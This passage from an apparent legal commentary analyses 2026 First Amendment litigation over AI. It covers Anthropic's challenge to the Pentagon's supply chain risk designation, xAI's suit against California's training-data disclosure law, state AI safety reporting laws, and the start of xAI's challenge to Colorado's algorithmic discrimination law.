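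Lin relied heavily on what officials had written to judge their motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". He and Trump said it had tried to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin took to mean public pressure, because the private emails had been polite. She also thought officials had little reason to announce the punishment on social media before starting the formal process unless they wanted to make an example of the company.

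The most damaging document was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March to justify the designation. He wrote that several things had raised the risk Anthropic posed, including its insistence on the usage restrictions and the fact that it had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". This makes it hard for the government's lawyers to argue that Anthropic's press statements played no part in the designation.

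But the memo also supports the government, since Michael listed the contract restrictions too. When officials have both a lawful and an unlawful reason for acting, the result often depends on who has to prove which reason mattered. Lin put that burden on the government. Its best argument was that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years, and it took no action against his company until the company refused the contract term.

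Lin gave two reasons for rejecting this argument. The weaker one relied on a court filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract's terms. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. But Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that the designation would follow if Anthropic did not agree. The filing is probably better evidence of how the government's lawyers later defended the designation than of what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had signed.

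Her other, stronger reason was that the two bans had been in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and approved Anthropic for classified work. Nobody there called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. If the restrictions themselves endangered soldiers, the Pentagon should have noticed earlier.

Lin also pointed out that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. This proves less than she suggests, because Hegseth had already set 27 February as the deadline. He would probably have acted that day even if Amodei had refused only in a private email, though perhaps less harshly.

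### Speech by government contractors

The government wanted Lin to apply a more lenient test, from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board had fired Marvin Pickering, a teacher, after he wrote to a local newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him, but it told judges to weigh a public employee's interest in speaking about public matters against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. A government office can therefore restrict what its staff say more than what the public says.

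The Court extended this approach to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held that contractors can sue over such retaliation, but that the government deserves some deference when it decides whom to work with.

Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply because Trump and Hegseth had gone well beyond ending a contract. They barred Anthropic from every federal agency, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with it even on projects unrelated to the military. At the hearing, the government's lawyer accepted that *Pickering* covers only decisions to keep or end a contractual relationship. Lin concluded that the administration had used its power to govern rather than its power as a customer.

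That seems right for the contractor boycott. A company that makes jet engines might use Claude to write its advertisements, and the Pentagon, as a customer, has no interest in stopping that. The government admitted that no statute authorised the boycott. It asked Lin to assume Hegseth hadn't meant what he wrote, but Hegseth never withdrew the statement.

Lin also applied *Pickering*, in case a higher court disagrees with her about it, and reached the same result. The Pentagon's lawyers explained its interest by saying that it had lost trust in Anthropic and so feared the company might tamper with its models. Lin accepted that national security is a weighty interest but found nothing to suggest that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with military operations or planned to.

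The technical evidence also undercut the Pentagon's original reasons. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's staff testified that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is on military systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence against this, and told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern". By then it was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future model.

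Officials had also kept working with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, a new Anthropic model used for cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He would not say yes or no. The Supreme Court had answered much the same question thirty years earlier in *Umbehr*, a case about a rubbish hauler's contract.

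Lin's alternative ruling would help Anthropic less in a narrower case, because she relied partly on how far the measures went beyond any plausible security need. If the Pentagon had merely let the contract lapse and chosen another supplier, a court applying *Pickering* might well have accepted lost trust as a good enough reason. Lin said several times that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor.

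Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. The record gives his concern some support. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. No commander would want to depend on such a call. That is a reason to buy a different model, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its own paperwork.

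### The D.C. Circuit finds no causal link

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, used almost the same retaliation test as Lin. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that excluding Claude was a serious adverse action, but he could "discern no causal connection between the two", in a passage Reason quotes from his opinion.

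Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still included it in the $200 million award. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas read Hegseth's post as being about the contract too. Despite the insults, Hegseth had complained that Anthropic would not give the Pentagon "full, unrestricted access" to its models, and had called this a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the government.

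The judges had hinted at this view in April, when they declined to suspend the exclusion. In their order, they described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Katsas also had to decide whether refusing a contract term could make a company a supply chain risk under the 2018 Act. Congress defined this as the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data ..." a system. Anthropic argued that all of these suggest bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority instead read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for whatever reason. On that reading, a supplier that trains its model to refuse certain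 tasks can be a risk even if everyone knows about the refusals and the supplier means well.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She read the Act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Because she thought the Act did not authorise the exclusion, she did not address the First Amendment question. The vote on retaliation was therefore 2–0, and her dissent does not endorse Lin's view of it.

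CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, thinks the majority has turned a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure American vendors. Such a broad power matters for speech because it makes a bad motive easier to hide. If any unwelcome restriction makes a company a supply chain risk, an official who wants to punish a critic only has to find one in the critic's contract.

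### Can both courts be right?

The two courts were not reviewing quite the same things.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2011 procurement law | 2018 supply chain Act |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Actions under review | Trump's ban for all agencies, Hegseth's contractor boycott, the designation under the 2011 law | Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
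| Why officials acted | Largely because of public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The government won |

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Lin held that a vendor does not become an "adversary" by asking questions or bargaining hard, and the 2018 Act does not contain the word "adversary". She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the 2011 law and its regulations require. For example, the rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

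But different statutes can't explain why the judges disagreed about retaliation, since both courts applied the First Amendment to the same officials' conduct in the same week of February. They disagreed partly because they read the evidence differently. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's public criticism, which Katsas took as a sign that the criticism didn't bother it. Lin thought the government was seeking a deal by email while preparing a public punishment. Michael's "very close" email fits her account better, because he sent it after the designation, but Hegseth made his threat conditional on the contract, which fits Katsas's better.

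The D.C. Circuit and Lin also described the background incidents differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform. Lin looked at a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had commented on the military operation to another software company, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. Neither incident looks like a sign of sabotage, but a customer might still reasonably worry about reliability, which is the kind of risk Katsas's reading of the 2018 Act allows the Pentagon to consider.

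Katsas stated the test as requiring Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, whereas Lin shifted part of that burden of proof to the government. Her approach helps the plaintiff considerably when the evidence of motive is mixed, as it is in Michael's memo.

Katsas has the better argument about the Pentagon's own use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract term that Anthropic refused, and customers often leave over such a refusal. Hegseth had also announced the consequence two days before Amodei's public statement. Lin has the better argument about the other measures. Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude for autonomous weapons gave the housing finance regulator no reason to stop using it, yet that agency did so within hours of Trump's post. Hegseth threatened a government-wide ban before the final refusal, so the refusal may have triggered even the widest measures. But it doesn't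 justify them, and the insults about Anthropic's ideology suggest why officials went so far.

### The Defense Production Act threat

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. Using it against Anthropic would have meant declaring the company essential to national security. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so neither court had to decide whether the Act would have let him remove the two restrictions.

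Anthropic would have had a respectable argument that a power to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders does not include a power to rewrite the seller's terms. The Pentagon already had access to Claude and was not waiting behind other customers. The dispute was about what it could do with the product. The government could answer that a product is not much use for national defence if the Pentagon may not use it as it needs to.

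Lin used the threat as evidence against the designation. She reasoned that Anthropic could hardly be essential to national security and a danger to it within the same week. The contradiction is real if the danger is sabotage, because nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying military software. Hegseth's post was similarly inconsistent, since he ordered Anthropic to continue its service for up to six months.

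The contradiction mostly disappears on Katsas's reading of the 2018 Act. If the risk is only that Claude comes with restrictions, the Pentagon could address it by forcing Anthropic to drop them or by getting rid of Claude. A valuable supplier can also be unreliable, and a buyer may worry more about reliability because the product is so useful. So the threat is good evidence against Michael's original warning about hidden backdoors, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon had no honest concern about the restrictions.

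The threat also changes how the First Amendment applies. A company can decline a contract if it dislikes an agency's terms, but it can't decline an order to supply. If the government issued such an order, it would be regulating Anthropic and couldn't defend its demand as an ordinary customer's specification.

### Contract limits, retraining and outputs

Anthropic mainly claimed retaliation in both courts, and neither ruling settles whether forcing a developer to change its terms or its model would be compelled speech. The answer probably depends on what the government orders the developer to change.

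An order to delete the two bans from the contract is the weakest case for compelled speech. Claude would answer as before, and Amodei could keep telling newspapers that Claude shouldn't be used for mass surveillance. The closest precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, in which law schools had to let military recruiters on campus but could still protest against them. Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and there is no reason to doubt its sincerity. But many business decisions reflect the owner's values, and the First Amendment does not treat all of them as speech. Anthropic's case would be much stronger if the Pentagon also made it declare that Claude was safe for autonomous weapons. Under both *Barnette* and *Alliance for Open Society*, the government cannot demand that kind of statement.

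Deleting the bans might not give the Pentagon everything it wanted, because Anthropic also builds limits into the model. According to the D.C. Circuit, the company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and trains it on a written constitution that includes respect for values such as privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might decline a lawful request even if the contract allowed it, and the Pentagon could then demand that Anthropic retrain it.

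Forced retraining raises a more serious speech problem. Apple argued in 2016 that making its engineers write code was compelled speech, but that code would only have been instructions for a phone. Anthropic's constitution is in English, and an order to rewrite its passage on privacy would interfere with a written judgment by people at the company, much like the editorial choices in *Moody*. An order to make Claude better at recognising tanks in satellite images would not interfere with such a judgment, although engineers would have to retrain the model in both cases. A court should therefore ask what the retraining is meant to change in the model.

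The government would have a better defence if it asked for a separate version for its own staff. Claude Gov shows that this is practical. Such a request would probably be lawful in a voluntary contract under *Rust v. Sullivan*, for the reasons that apply to politically neutral chatbots. *Rust* would help the government much less if it compelled the work under the Defense Production Act, because the clinics in that case could turn down the money.

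Forced changes to outputs vary the most in how strong a First Amendment claim they support. Suppose the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to make its public chatbot tell every user that military surveillance protects their freedom. That would be like the compulsory licence plate motto in *Wooley*, and almost certainly unconstitutional. Anthropic's claim would be weaker if the same sentence appeared only on a classified system, to officials whose department had written it, because the public would not see it and the officials would know its source.

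Some outputs, such as a firing command that Claude sends straight to a drone, would have no protection under *Corley*. So the compelled speech cases may do little to help a developer that objects to autonomous weapons, even though few uses of AI could do more harm. The developer would have to rely on the limits Congress has placed on the Pentagon's powers, or on its right to refuse the contract. It would still have the right to criticise the Pentagon, and officials could not lawfully punish it for doing so even if their demand was otherwise valid.

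### Where the cases stand

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns that American companies now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

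Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary and argues from the legislative history that Congress had different threats in mind when it passed the 2018 Act. If the full court agrees, it could rule for Anthropic on the statute alone, as Henderson would have done, without deciding the retaliation question.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

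In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final judgment in August. Any appeal from that judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day delay before her permanent injunction took effect.

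Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including work that contractors do for it. Other agencies cannot carry out Trump's ban, and Hegseth cannot stop military contractors from using Claude in their other work.

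## xAI v. Bonta: can a state compel disclosure of training data?

California's AB 2013 requires almost every developer that offers generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of its training data, but doesn't tell developers how to build a model. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025, arguing that the requirement is compelled speech. A trial judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The Ninth Circuit's ruling could also affect laws on AI safety reports, because they also make companies publish statements about their own products.

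### What developers have to publish

Developers post the summary on their own websites. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 but covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It has no exemption for small companies, but it exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and military and national security systems available only to a federal body.

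The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes the twelve topics that a summary must address:

- **Origin:** who supplied or owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data and when it first used them.
- **Contents:** the types of data, roughly how many data points there are, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information.
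- **Use:** how the datasets further the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated for the purpose.

The summaries published so far are brief. Both OpenAI's and xAI's list broad categories of sources, which in OpenAI's case include public material, data from partners, and information from users. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on her drawings might learn from its summary where to look, but the summary does not list individual works.

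xAI says it posted its summary as a precaution and fears that California will find it inadequate. So the practical dispute is over how much more detail the state can demand.

### Speech, secrets and vagueness

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a company from having to state facts as well as opinions. It relies on *Riley* (1988), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made professional fundraisers disclose how much of the money they raised went to charity.

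xAI also accuses California of viewpoint discrimination, partly because of the exemptions. It says the state treats training data for aviation or military models as important enough to keep secret, but not data for creative writing. This is a weak argument, since the exemptions depend on what a system does and not on any opinion it expresses. xAI's other evidence is better. A state Senate analysis described the law as a way to "identify and mitigate biases", and xAI fears that officials could influence Grok's opinions by putting pressure on its choice of data.

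The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. xAI says its data sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods are valuable because rivals don't know them. AB 2013 offers no compensation and no way to mark information as confidential. xAI cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that would have made cigarette companies disclose the ingredients in their products.

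Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to follow. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", or specify whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. The twelve topics are also only a minimum, because under the statute the summary is "not limited to" them.

### The questions a court asks about a compelled disclosure

Governments require businesses to disclose many things, such as the fat in food and the side effects of medicines. When a business objects, courts usually ask three questions.

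1. **Is the speech commercial?** The clearest example is an advertisement, which proposes a sale. The Ninth Circuit also includes some statements that inform people about an actual or potential purchase. If the speech isn't commercial, the court will probably apply strict scrutiny.
2. **Is the information purely factual and uncontroversial?** If so, the state can ask for the lenient test from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to mention them. Under this test, a disclosure rule must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.
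3. **If *Zauderer* doesn't apply, does the law pass *Central Hudson*?** That 1980 case concerned a ban on advertising by electric utilities. The state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

Judges disagree about which disclosures *Zauderer* covers. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe a broad view, that it covers factual commercial disclosures in general, and a narrower minority view, that it covers only those that prevent deception. The narrow view would weaken California's case, since nobody has accused xAI of misleading its customers about training data.

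### How the lenient path narrowed

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) gave businesses a way to avoid *Zauderer*'s lenient test. California had required certain clinics, many of them crisis pregnancy centres that oppose abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court held that the test did not apply, partly because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic.

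The Ninth Circuit first read this narrowly. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) it upheld a city rule requiring phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to radiation above federal guidelines. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels were stricter, rejecting cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because the scientific evidence was in dispute.

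In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court accepted that a state might require a company to publish its existing moderation policies. But this law made companies describe their policies in the state's categories, and so reveal their opinions on contentious political topics. The court therefore held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

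*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) extended this reasoning to risk reports. It concerned California's law on children's online privacy, not the later law on personalised feeds. The privacy law required businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit found that this made companies "opine on" what was harmful. It again applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

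Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be distinguishing disclosures that tell users how a product works from those that undercut the company's own message. That explains many of the results, but not *CTIA*, because telling customers that phones may exceed a radiation guideline undercuts a phone retailer's message. A better predictor may be whether a company can comply by reporting something it already knows, without forming an opinion at the state's request.

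### Why Judge Bernal let the law stand

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in southern California refused xAI a preliminary injunction. PPC Land reported that he found xAI had standing because the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. But he thought xAI had not shown that it would probably win.

He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A hospital, for example, might want to know for nonpolitical reasons whether a model was trained on medical data. He acknowledged that some customers would use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but thought they were entitled to do so.

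Bernal also rejected xAI's claim that California was trying to change Grok's opinions. xAI had quoted a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but the quote came from a labour federation that supported the law, not from a legislator or the statute. This doesn't fully answer xAI's claim, because California now argues on appeal that the summaries help people see where a system's biases might come from. But telling customers about possible bias is very different from punishing a developer for it.

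He then applied *Central Hudson*. He said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. This is the weakest part of his ruling, because the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind him, expressly held in *CTIA* that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception.

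The choice of test matters because *Central Hudson* requires California to show that the law directly advances the state's interests. California says a high-level summary won't reveal any secrets, but a summary that lists only "public internet data" won't tell customers much either, which makes that harder to show. If California demands more detail to make the summaries useful, xAI's complaints about burden and trade secrets become stronger. Bernal thought consumers could make some use of the summaries, but he left open whether later evidence would show otherwise. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its speech claim.

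xAI's other claims failed mainly for lack of detail. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had not identified a particular secret that the law would expose, which it could have tried to do in a sealed filing. On vagueness, Bernal noted that a list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

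### The appeal

xAI's opening brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It argues that commercial speech means speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and that xAI has no economic motive to publish these summaries. California replied in July that the law gives consumers facts for comparing models, which is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

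A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), answered xAI in more detail in a brief supporting the state. It points out that the Supreme Court said commercial speech is "usually" defined as a proposal to trade, and that xAI left out "usually" when it quoted the sentence. It also argues that companies rarely want to make the disclosures that laws require. A drug company, for example, has no commercial reason to advertise a dangerous side effect. If the lenient test applied only to willing speakers, it would cover very few disclosure laws.

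The two sides also disagree about *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit case on drug manufacturers, which Bernal relied on. In that case, companies reported to a state agency, which published the information unless it was a trade secret. xAI says AB 2013 is different because it makes developers address the public directly. The nonprofit replies that this doesn't affect whether the speech is commercial, which seems right. But it does matter for the trade-secret claim, because under AB 2013 no official checks for trade secrets before publication.

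xAI has a better argument about two of the twelve topics, which ask how the datasets further the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned them. A developer can answer that it removed duplicates to save computing time, and nobody would call that political. If California insisted on knowing why a developer had excluded a particular news site, the answer could reveal an editorial opinion, as the reports in *X Corp.* did.

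The nonprofit compares the summaries to ingredient labels and says xAI itself compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing. The comparison helps California on the speech claim, but it also makes *Philip Morris* relevant again, because the ingredients in that case were the trade secrets. In its September reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

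xAI also says consumers learn more from tests of how a model performs. AI researchers supporting California have a good response. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model has already seen the test questions. Its score then overstates its ability. A brief summary might not expose the problem, but it could at least tell researchers when the developer collected the data.

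The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for stronger speech rights, supports a relaxed test for laws that spread accurate information about commercial products. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute says the public needs to know more about systems whose makers control nearly all the information about them.

At the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is hard to answer under AB 2013 because the law's list of topics is open-ended. California could narrow the dispute by saying that a summary as detailed as OpenAI's complies.

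Popular AI reported that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. The appeals court could uphold his refusal because xAI offered too little evidence, without settling which test applies. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI would threaten safety-disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, although California's supporters think xAI will probably lose.

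### A similar law survives in New York

X, another Musk company, has already lost a similar case in New York. The state's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires social media platforms to report how they deal with several kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. X argued that the law exposed it to lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech". Judge John Cronan, in Manhattan, dismissed the suit on 26 August 2026.

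Cronan used the language of *Zauderer*, describing the required information as "purely factual and uncontroversial" (Stempel, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*, 2026). He found that the law reasonably served New York's interest in helping people make informed choices about social media. He wrote that "the First Amendment poses no obstacle" to a law that only requires companies to describe their services truthfully (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation*, 2026).

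This is hard to reconcile with *X Corp.*, in which the same company defeated a California law about many of the same topics. Cronan was free to disagree because New York is in the Second Circuit, which had been friendlier to disclosure requirements in *Volokh v. James* (2025). The court said there that requiring factual information about a company's terms of service does not make the disclosure controversial.

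The two courts can view the same report differently because a platform's rule on hate speech is a controversial opinion, but the rule's existence and wording are facts. Cronan's approach is more convincing if a platform is allowed to copy out its rule or say that it has none. The Ninth Circuit's worry is more serious if the platform has to sort its decisions into categories it doesn't use, because a company that rejects the idea of "disinformation" would have to apply the state's concept to its own decisions.

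### Safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require more judgment from developers than AB 2013 does. SB 53 requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

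| Duty | Mostly fact | Mostly judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The procedures and limits a company already uses | What counts as an acceptable risk, if the company has never decided |
| Risk assessment | Which tests it ran, who ran them and the results | How likely the model is to cause a catastrophe |
| Incident report | What happened, when, and what the company did | Why it happened and how dangerous it was |

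The commercial speech question is harder here than for training data. A bank choosing a chatbot may care where its training data came from, but probably cares less about whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. The people most at risk may never use the product. A developer could therefore argue that the framework is a report on public policy and has little to do with any sale.

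The states can answer that product labels also protect people other than the buyer. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld labels that disclosed mercury in products and explained how to dispose of them safely. xAI itself complains in its motion that AB 2013 "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks", which implies that a law requiring such warnings would be easier to justify. The state's interest may be stronger in that case, but the glyphosate ruling shows that a warning about a disputed danger can also make *Zauderer* harder to use.

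A requirement to publish a safety framework has the best chance of surviving a compelled-speech challenge if the company already follows one. Publishing it then resembles publishing existing moderation policies, which *X Corp.* suggested a state could require. The developer chooses its own tests and limits, and doesn't have to agree with the state about how dangerous AI is. A company with no framework would have to write one, even if it believed that catastrophic risk from AI is a fantasy. It could say so in the document, but it would still have to discuss a category the state defined. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident.

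A developer challenging the risk assessments would rely on *NetChoice*, where a state also required companies to assess risks and explain how they would reduce them. The states' best answer is that those companies had to judge whether *content* was harmful to children, while a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's computers measures what the model does. *NetChoice* is a closer comparison when the risk depends on information, such as a chatbot explaining how to grow a pathogen, though the state still isn't asking the company to judge anyone's political opinions.

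For example, a developer might report that its model completed six of ten simulated cyberattacks and that the company had set its own limit at eight. Both statements are factual, even if experts disagree about whether eight was a sensible limit. If the developer had to declare that the model posed an "acceptable" risk to Californians, it would be expressing an opinion. A state that wants its law to survive a court challenge should ask for the results and the limit. It can let the company explain what they mean and let outside experts disagree.

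Incident reports look safest because they mostly describe events, such as an intruder stealing a model's weights. They also go to officials, who can keep sensitive details private. Reporting to the government doesn't by itself remove the First Amendment problem, since the companies in *X Corp.* also submitted their reports to the state. But a developer that reports a theft doesn't have to take a position on hate speech or the future of AI. It would have a stronger objection if it also had to say whether the incident shows that its models are too dangerous to release.

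SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, which makes a trade-secret claim like xAI's harder to bring. The speech claim may depend partly on which state the developer sues. Under current precedent, the RAISE Act would probably face a less demanding test in New York than SB 53 would in California, even though the two laws require much the same documents.

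## xAI against Colorado and Minnesota: laws on what models may produce

In 2026 xAI also challenged two state laws that go beyond disclosure and affect what a model produces. Colorado's law required developers to guard against discrimination when people use AI to make important decisions about others, and Minnesota's law banned tools that make realistic fake nudes of real people. No court has yet decided whether either law violates the First Amendment.

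### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in May 2024 and later postponed it to 30 June 2026. It covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a mortgage or a university place. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect Coloradans from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the statute defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Businesses that used the systems had to carry out annual impact assessments, among other duties, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

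Because of the word "impact", the law covered unintended harm. For example, a model that marks down applicants with employment gaps may reject more mothers than fathers. When he signed the bill, Governor Jared Polis objected that anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. But federal employment law has covered some unintended effects since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned job tests that screened out black workers and had little to do with the job.

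The statute exempted the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A company could therefore use a model to find more female applicants for engineering jobs, but the wording doesn't obviously let the company favour women in hiring decisions.

### How xAI says the law would change Grok

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argues that the duty would force it to dilute or withhold statistically accurate answers that might disadvantage a protected group. It calls the diversity exception viewpoint discrimination, because Colorado would punish one kind of disparity and allow another. It also relies on users' right to receive Grok's answers, and attacks the law's disclosure duties much as it attacked California's. Its other claims concern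 vagueness, interstate commerce and equal protection.

To show that developers make editorial choices, xAI imagines a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Oklahoma City's star as the best basketball player. It also quotes Grok's published system prompts, which instruct Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if the evidence supports them. Because people at xAI wrote those instructions, they are similar to the written standards that helped the platforms in Florida. But the instructions mostly deal with how Grok answers political questions, whereas SB 24-205 dealt with decisions about individuals.

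### Wedding websites and job applications

xAI relies on a Supreme Court case that also came from Colorado. Lorie Smith, a web designer, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings, and feared that the state's anti-discrimination law would require her to. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) the Court ruled for her by six votes to three. It held that her websites would be speech and that Colorado could not make her create speech she disagreed with. The dissenters thought the law regulated only whom a business must serve.

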